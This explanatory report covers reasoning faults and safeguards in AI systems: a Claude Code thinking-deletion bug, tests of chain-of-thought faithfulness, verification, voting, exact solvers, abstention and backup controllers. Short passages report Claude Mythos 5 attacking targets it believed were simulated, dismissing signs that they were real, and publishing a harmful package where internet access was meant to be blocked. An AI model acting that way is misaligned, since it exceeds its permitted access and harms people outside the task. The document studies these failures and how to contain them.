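Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort setting from high to medium because Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable on most tasks. Users could raise the setting, but most left it at the default. Anthropic restored the higher default after users said they preferred better answers to faster ones.

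Claude Code deleted its earlier thinking because of a bug in a change meant to save time. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete old thinking once, when the user returned. Instead it deleted everything but the latest block of thinking on every turn for the rest of the session. It kept working, but with less and less record of why it had made its earlier decisions. The bug also stopped Claude Code from reusing text it had already processed. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner, a symptom that had seemed unrelated.

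Anthropic had trouble reproducing the bug because it occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments helped hide it. One changed how the program displayed thinking and suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested versions meant for the public. The bug had also passed code reviews and automated tests. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

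The instruction to write less limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of tests had shown no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a wider range of tests while removing lines from the instructions, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It removed the limit immediately. Anthropic said the limit caused harm in combination with other changes to the instructions, so testing each line alone might have understated the harm.

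The complaints were confusing because the lower effort setting and the deletion bug were both in effect from 26 March to 7 April. A user who raised the effort setting in an affected session could still have seen the agent forget things, and might have concluded that effort made no difference. Starting a new session would have stopped the deletions, at least until that session had been idle for an hour, but the user would also have had to raise the effort setting from its lower default to remove both causes.

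The changes also affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Its account includes no estimate of how much each change contributed.

### What a chain of thought can show

A language model's chain of thought resembles the record that Meta-AQUA kept of its decisions, but it is weaker evidence of what caused the model's answer. The program that made Meta-AQUA's decisions also produced the record. A language model's answer can depend on things its chain of thought doesn't mention, such as a suggestive phrase in the question. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately reflects what led to the answer.

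One test of faithfulness is to add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C far more often with the hint than without it, the hint affected its answers, and a chain of thought that justifies C without mentioning the professor leaves out a cause. Another test is to change a step in the chain of thought and let the model continue. If the answer rarely changes, it probably didn't depend much on that step.

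An investigator who relies on the text can also blame a cause that made little difference. In Anthropic's replays of an attack by Mythos 5, evidence that changed what the model wrote about its target did little to change its actions. Someone who read only the text might have blamed the attack on the model's belief that its targets were simulated.

When the Claude Code bug caused the agent to lose its earlier thinking, the agent became forgetful and repetitive. This is evidence that a chain of thought can hold information the model needs in later steps, even if it gives a poor account of why the model acted.

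A model's written reasoning can also suggest which cause to test first. For instance, DeepSeek-R1 wrote down doubts about unsolvable maths problems but answered them anyway. That was a reason to investigate why it answered, rather than whether it had noticed that something was missing.

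## Which safeguards catch or contain reasoning faults?

A system can often catch a wrong conclusion, or limit the resulting harm, even if nobody has found the cause. Removing the cause is better where it works, but Song and colleagues report that biases reduced in one context often return in another.

### Checking an answer

Checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. Solving a Sudoku may mean trying a huge number of arrangements, but a finished grid needs only 27 checks, one for each row, column and box. Checking the answer to a factual question is no easier than finding it, because a checker has to know a treaty's date or look it up to judge whether the stated date is right.

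There is a well-known shortcut for checking the product of two matrices (grids of numbers), although Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) say in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that there is none. To check that *A* × *B* = *C*, a system can multiply both sides by a random vector of zeros and ones and compare the results. For 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, this takes about 3 million steps instead of a billion. Each try catches a wrong product at least half the time, so ten tries miss fewer than one in 1,000.

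The most dependable checkers work on formal proofs. A person or a language model writes out every step in an exact language, and a small program accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. An invalid step can get through only if the checker has a bug, however unreliable the search for the proof was. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that checkers this sound that need so little computation exist only for formal proofs, program execution and the rules of games. Even a correct proof may be about the wrong thing. For example, a proof that a robot never enters a square marked as occupied doesn't stop it from entering an occupied square that the map marks as free.

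Programmers more often rely on tests, which run a program on sample inputs. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) points out that test suites cover only some of the possible inputs, so wrong programs can pass. Checkers also reject right answers. One grading program for GSM8K looks for the words "The answer is" followed by a number, and *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that it marks many correct answers wrong because they are worded differently.

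Both kinds of mistake limit what checking can achieve. Suppose that a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, and that a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 27 right ones and 7 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right 79% of the time. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of returning a right answer when a system draws *N* answers and picks at random among those accepted:

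(*a*/*s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ)

Here *a* is the chance that an answer is both right and accepted, and *s* is the chance that it is accepted at all.

| Answers drawn | At least one is right | The system returns a right one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 27% |
| 3 | 66% | 57% |
| 10 | 97% | 78% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 79% |

The checker does harm when there is only one answer to check, because it sometimes rejects a right answer and leaves no alternative. Having more than about ten answers adds almost no benefit.

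Real checkers have similar ceilings. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that people grading maths solutions by hand rejected some that automatic grading had accepted, and that this gap remained however many solutions the system generated. Iyengar also reports that the standard tests in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. A stronger model's mistakes are probably subtler, so a test suite that was good enough for one model may be too weak for its successor.

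When no exact check exists, developers use another language model or a reward model to check answers. Lu and colleagues measured the benefit as the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the share of all answers that are right. In the example above, that is 79 − 30 = 49 points. They tested 37 models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, on nine sets of problems. The benefit was smallest when a model checked its own answers and usually largest when it checked answers from a model in a different family. It was larger for logic puzzles and maths than for factual questions.

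Models that were better at solving problems gained no more from checking their own answers than weaker models did, perhaps partly because they had already checked their work while answering. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their answers and DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1–2% for two older model families.

### When the checker makes the same mistake

A checker is least useful when it shares the false premise that misled the reasoner. *Verification Trap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added a misleading sentence to programming problems, such as a claim that a list is sorted, without changing the task. A language model wrote 64 programs for each problem. A verifier working from the same misleading text then wrote tests to choose among them, and hidden tests checked whether the chosen program was correct.

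With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the share of problems solved on an extended version of HumanEval fell from 86% to 72%, although at least one of the 64 programs was correct for 84% of the problems. The false premise had also affected the tests. The share of tests with an input that contradicted the premise fell by 18.9 percentage points.

One problem was to determine whether exchanging numbers between two lists could make every number in the first list even. The chosen program treated every number after the first even one in the second list as even too. Sorting the list wouldn't make this correct, as 2, 3, 4 shows, but the verifier's tests didn't include the kind of list, mixing odd and even numbers, that would have exposed the mistake. One of the other 63 programs checked every number and did better on the hidden tests.

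With a smaller model, more tests from the same verifier raised the share of problems solved from 77.0% to only 78.0%, and drawing more programs lowered it slightly. A separate check for fragile assumptions, which didn't rely on the false premise, raised it from 77.0% to 81.8%, close to the 82.1% the system achieved without the misleading sentence. That gain is only seven problems out of about 150.

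Passing a check is weak evidence that reasoning is sound if the checker was likely to miss the mistake. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes using one model to attack another's economic proofs, and warns that a flawed lemma both models accept would go undetected.

### Voting

If three reasoners are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. All three are right in 51.2% of cases, and exactly two are right in 38.4%. Voting lowers accuracy if each reasoner is usually wrong. On yes-or-no questions, the majority of three reasoners with 40% accuracy is right only 35.2% of the time.

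If three voters make the same mistake because they share a false premise, voting can't correct it. Suppose a shared premise misleads all three in 10% of cases and their other mistakes are independent. If each is right 80% of the time overall, the majority is right about 87% of the time, and adding voters who share the premise can't raise that above 90%.

Researchers measure the overlap as an error correlation, ρ, which is 0 for independent mistakes and 1 for mistakes that always occur together. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses a standard formula for how many independent votes *N* attempts are worth:

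*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

When the mistakes in repeated attempts have a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts count as only 2.6 independent votes, and no number of attempts counts as more than 3.3. The paper tried to make a single model's mistakes less alike by giving each attempt a different strategy, such as working backwards. Changing the prompts moved the model's score in a maths competition by at most about 2 points, while the scores of a larger and a smaller model differed by 8 points.

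*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gives the error rate that remains with unlimited voters:

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ)

α is each voter's error rate, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores that determine the voters' answers. This correlation is usually higher than the correlation between their mistakes. If each voter is wrong 20% of the time, the remaining error is 0.4% when ρ is 0.1, about 9% when it is 0.4, and 17% when it is 0.8.

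Measured correlations between models' errors vary widely and are often high. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical between human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. The errors of different models correlated at 0.59, so 30 estimates were worth only 1.65 independent ones.

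Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the correlation among Gemini models. Between a leading model and an open-weight model, the correlation was only 0.07. Mixing the two kinds adds independent evidence, but it doesn't always produce the most accurate majority vote, probably because the weaker judges make more mistakes.

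*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this, because accurate models would agree on the right answer and be marked wrong.

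A vote can therefore be only slightly more accurate than the best single model, or less accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three judges cost three times as much as the best single judge, and its accuracy was 89.61% compared with 89.55%.

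A simple majority may also be the wrong rule. Suppose a car has three independent pedestrian detectors, each of which misses 5% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm in 2% of empty scenes. If the car brakes only when at least two detectors report a pedestrian, it misses 0.7% of pedestrians and brakes needlessly in 0.1% of empty scenes. If one report is enough, it misses about 0.01% but brakes needlessly in 6%. The better rule depends on how much worse it is to hit someone than to brake needlessly, and on whether all three detectors fail together in the dark. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses the measured error patterns of 28 language models to choose the number of votes required when one type of mistake is worse than the other.

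### Handing exact work to a solver

A language model can avoid many slips by passing exact calculations to an ordinary program. The model writes the problem in a form the program accepts, the program solves it, and the model reports the result. This method sharply raised accuracy on the rearrangement puzzles that Guo and colleagues used. They also tested four models on software, web and database tasks, where the accuracy of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 21–36% to 84–93%.

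Depending on the model, 6–24% of the puzzle runs still failed. Guo and colleagues attribute these failures to formatting, reading and copying errors that the model made when exchanging information with the solver. Smaller models made more of these errors. The results are an upper limit on the solver's benefit, because the solver was exact and the puzzles were already precise, which gave the models little opportunity to misstate them.

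Everyday requests are harder to state formally. Suppose someone asks the delivery robot to bring medicine before noon and keep it cold, but the model passes only the deadline to the solver. The solver then finds the best route for the problem it received, which leaves the medicine in the sun for two hours. A better solver would return the same route, so someone has to compare the formal problem, or the finished plan, with the original request. A second model can do this, but it should work from the person's own words, because the first model's summary may omit the need to keep the medicine cold.

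Some exact problems are too hard for any solver to finish in time, and the model must not treat a timeout as proof that no solution exists.

### Declining to answer

A system can avoid some wrong answers by answering only when it is confident enough. This requires calibrated confidence, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Suppose a calibrated system has 95% confidence in 40 of its answers, 80% in another 30 and 50% in the last 30. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and declining to answer scores 0.

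| Questions it answers | Share answered | Accuracy on those | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of them | 100% | 77% | 8 |
| Those with at least 80% confidence | 70% | 89% | 38 |
| Those with 95% confidence | 40% | 95% | 32 |

In general, if a wrong answer loses *c* points, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 75% here. The most accurate policy withholds too many useful answers to be the best one in this example.

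Calibration alone isn't enough to identify which answers a system should withhold. A system that gave all of these answers 77% confidence would also be calibrated, but identical scores can't separate the answers to withhold from the rest.

Withholding doubtful answers can mean losing correct ones. In an example from Iyengar, a coding agent allowed one attempt at each software problem solved 32.5% of them. When a language model checked the agent's changes and blocked those it thought less than 50% likely to be right, the figure fell to 25.1%, so the filter had blocked more than a fifth of the correct changes. These figures don't measure the benefit of blocking wrong changes, which might be worth more to a company whose software is already in use. With four or more attempts to choose from, a strict filter worked better.

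Some warning signs are available before anyone knows the right answer. He and colleagues trained a small predictor to estimate when their system would choose a wrong program despite having a right one, using only information such as how the 64 candidate programs scored on the verifier's tests. Given one problem where the system made this mistake and one where it did not, the predictor ranked the first as riskier about 85% of the time. A system could decline to answer when the predicted risk was high, although He and colleagues say setting a reliable threshold needs further study.

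### Noticing trouble while acting

Checking a finished answer is too late for a robot that is already acting on it. Michael Anderson and Donald Perlis proposed the metacognitive loop, in which a system watches its own performance and intervenes when something unexpected happens. The delivery robot could use it as follows:

1. Note: the robot expected to reach the corner in 40 seconds, but 60 have passed.
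2. Assess: it looks for a cause. The wheels have turned but the camera image has hardly changed, so the wheels are probably slipping.
3. Guide: it chooses a response, such as slowing down, trusting its wheel measurements less or asking for help.

The loop doesn't require designers to foresee every fault, because a violated expectation can reveal one that nobody anticipated. Filter consistency tests apply the same idea to sensor readings. But the system needs expectations to check, and a fault that violates none of them goes unnoticed. False alarms also add up. If the robot checks 20 expectations a second and each check raises a false alarm once in 100,000 times, it will stop to investigate a false alarm about every 83 minutes.

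A system can notice a warning sign and still dismiss it if its assessment is biased. Claude Mythos 5 did this when it explained away signs that the systems it was attacking were real. Separate copies of the model judged the same evidence more accurately, so an independent checker helps with assessment too.

Unexpected events are common even in successful missions. Thierauf and Scheutz analysed reports from 445 dives by Sentry, an underwater research robot, in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*. Something did not go as planned on 192 dives (43%), but 421 of the 445 (95%) still achieved their main goals. On one dive, a methane sensor attached to the robot's recovery hook caused so much drag that the robot drifted off its survey lines at speeds above 0.6 metres per second. It still covered the planned altitudes, and the operators limited its speed on later dives.

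These figures include problems that operators solved, and Thierauf and Scheutz don't give separate counts, so the figures don't measure how well the robot detected its own faults. Two language models did much of the classification. They fully agreed on 68% of the detailed cases, and the researchers settled the rest by hand. The reports still suggest that watching for only one kind of cause would miss many failures, because hardware, software, the environment and human error each contributed and none caused a majority.

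Thierauf and Scheutz note that recovery routines are often fixed responses to failures that developers anticipated. They propose that robots record which conditions lead to which failures, so that a planner can avoid those conditions. For example, if switching on one power channel repeatedly overloads the electrical system, the robot could plan future tasks without that channel.

### A simple controller in reserve

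Engineers can contain a fault without diagnosing it by pairing a robot's complex controller with a simple backup. The complex controller normally drives the robot. A monitor repeatedly checks whether the backup could still bring the robot to safety, and switches to the backup before that becomes impossible. Only the monitor and the backup have to be simple enough for engineers to analyse thoroughly.

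Suppose that the backup stops the delivery robot by braking. At speed *v*, with braking *b* and a delay *t* before the brakes act, the robot needs a distance of

*vt* + *v*²/(2*b*)

A system moving at 2 metres per second that brakes at 1 metre per second squared after a 0.1-second delay needs 2.2 metres to stop. The backup must take over before an obstacle is closer than this. If the monitor's decision time raises the total delay to 0.5 seconds, the stopping distance grows to 3 metres. At 4 metres per second with a 0.1-second delay, it is 8.4 metres.

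A backup works only if there is enough time left for it to act. Uber's test car in Tempe recognised the danger about a second too late to stop within its braking limits. Handing control to a person also takes time, because the person has to notice the warning, understand the situation and react.

Stopping is often a good backup for a ground robot, but it isn't always safe. A robot that stops on a railway crossing may be hit by a train, and the Waymo cars that stopped at dark traffic lights blocked the road. An aircraft can stop in mid-air only if it can hover, and only while its power lasts. The monitor therefore has to check where the backup would leave the robot. At a railway crossing, the robot should wait before the tracks until there is room for it on the far side, because once it is on the tracks, driving on may be safer than braking.

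A backup controller can also fail along with the main one if both use the same wrong information. ispace's lander was 5 kilometres up when its software estimated an altitude of zero. Even a simple backup would have had the wrong altitude if it had relied on that estimate.

For a software agent, the simple controller can be a program that blocks any action not on an approved list. If the tests had blocked internet access as intended, Mythos 5 could not have published its harmful package, whatever it believed about the internet. The program doesn't stop harmful actions that are on the list, and a strict list also blocks some legitimate work.

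### What each safeguard costs

Checking and voting share a computing budget with the reasoning they protect, so more of them can leave too little for finding an answer. Iyengar compared ways to divide a fixed budget between generating answers and asking language models to judge them. On GPQA's science questions, one judgement per answer scored 2.6 percentage points below the best division, and nine scored 3.8 points below it. On MATH-500, one judgement per answer was nearly ideal. Iyengar's method chooses the division after a trial on questions with known answers, and it came within 0.1 points of the best on both sets.

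| Safeguard | Limit it relaxes | What it uses | What still gets through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent check | Computation, because a quick, unreliable search can be enough | Computing power, and sometimes known test cases | Mistakes that the checker shares or can't detect |
| Voting | Computation, because separate attempts can cancel random slips | Several times the computing power | Mistakes that most voters share |
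| Exact solver | Memory and accuracy over many steps | Solving time, which can grow exponentially | A misstated problem |
| Declining to answer | Information, because the system needn't answer without enough of it | Useful answers, and the time of whoever handles the rest | Confident mistakes |
| Metacognitive loop | Information, because the system learns from surprises as it acts | Sensing, computing power and time lost to false alarms | Faults that violate no expectation |
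| Backup controller | Time, because the main controller can be late without causing a crash | Speed, distance or freedom to act | Wrong information that both controllers use, and dangers noticed too late |
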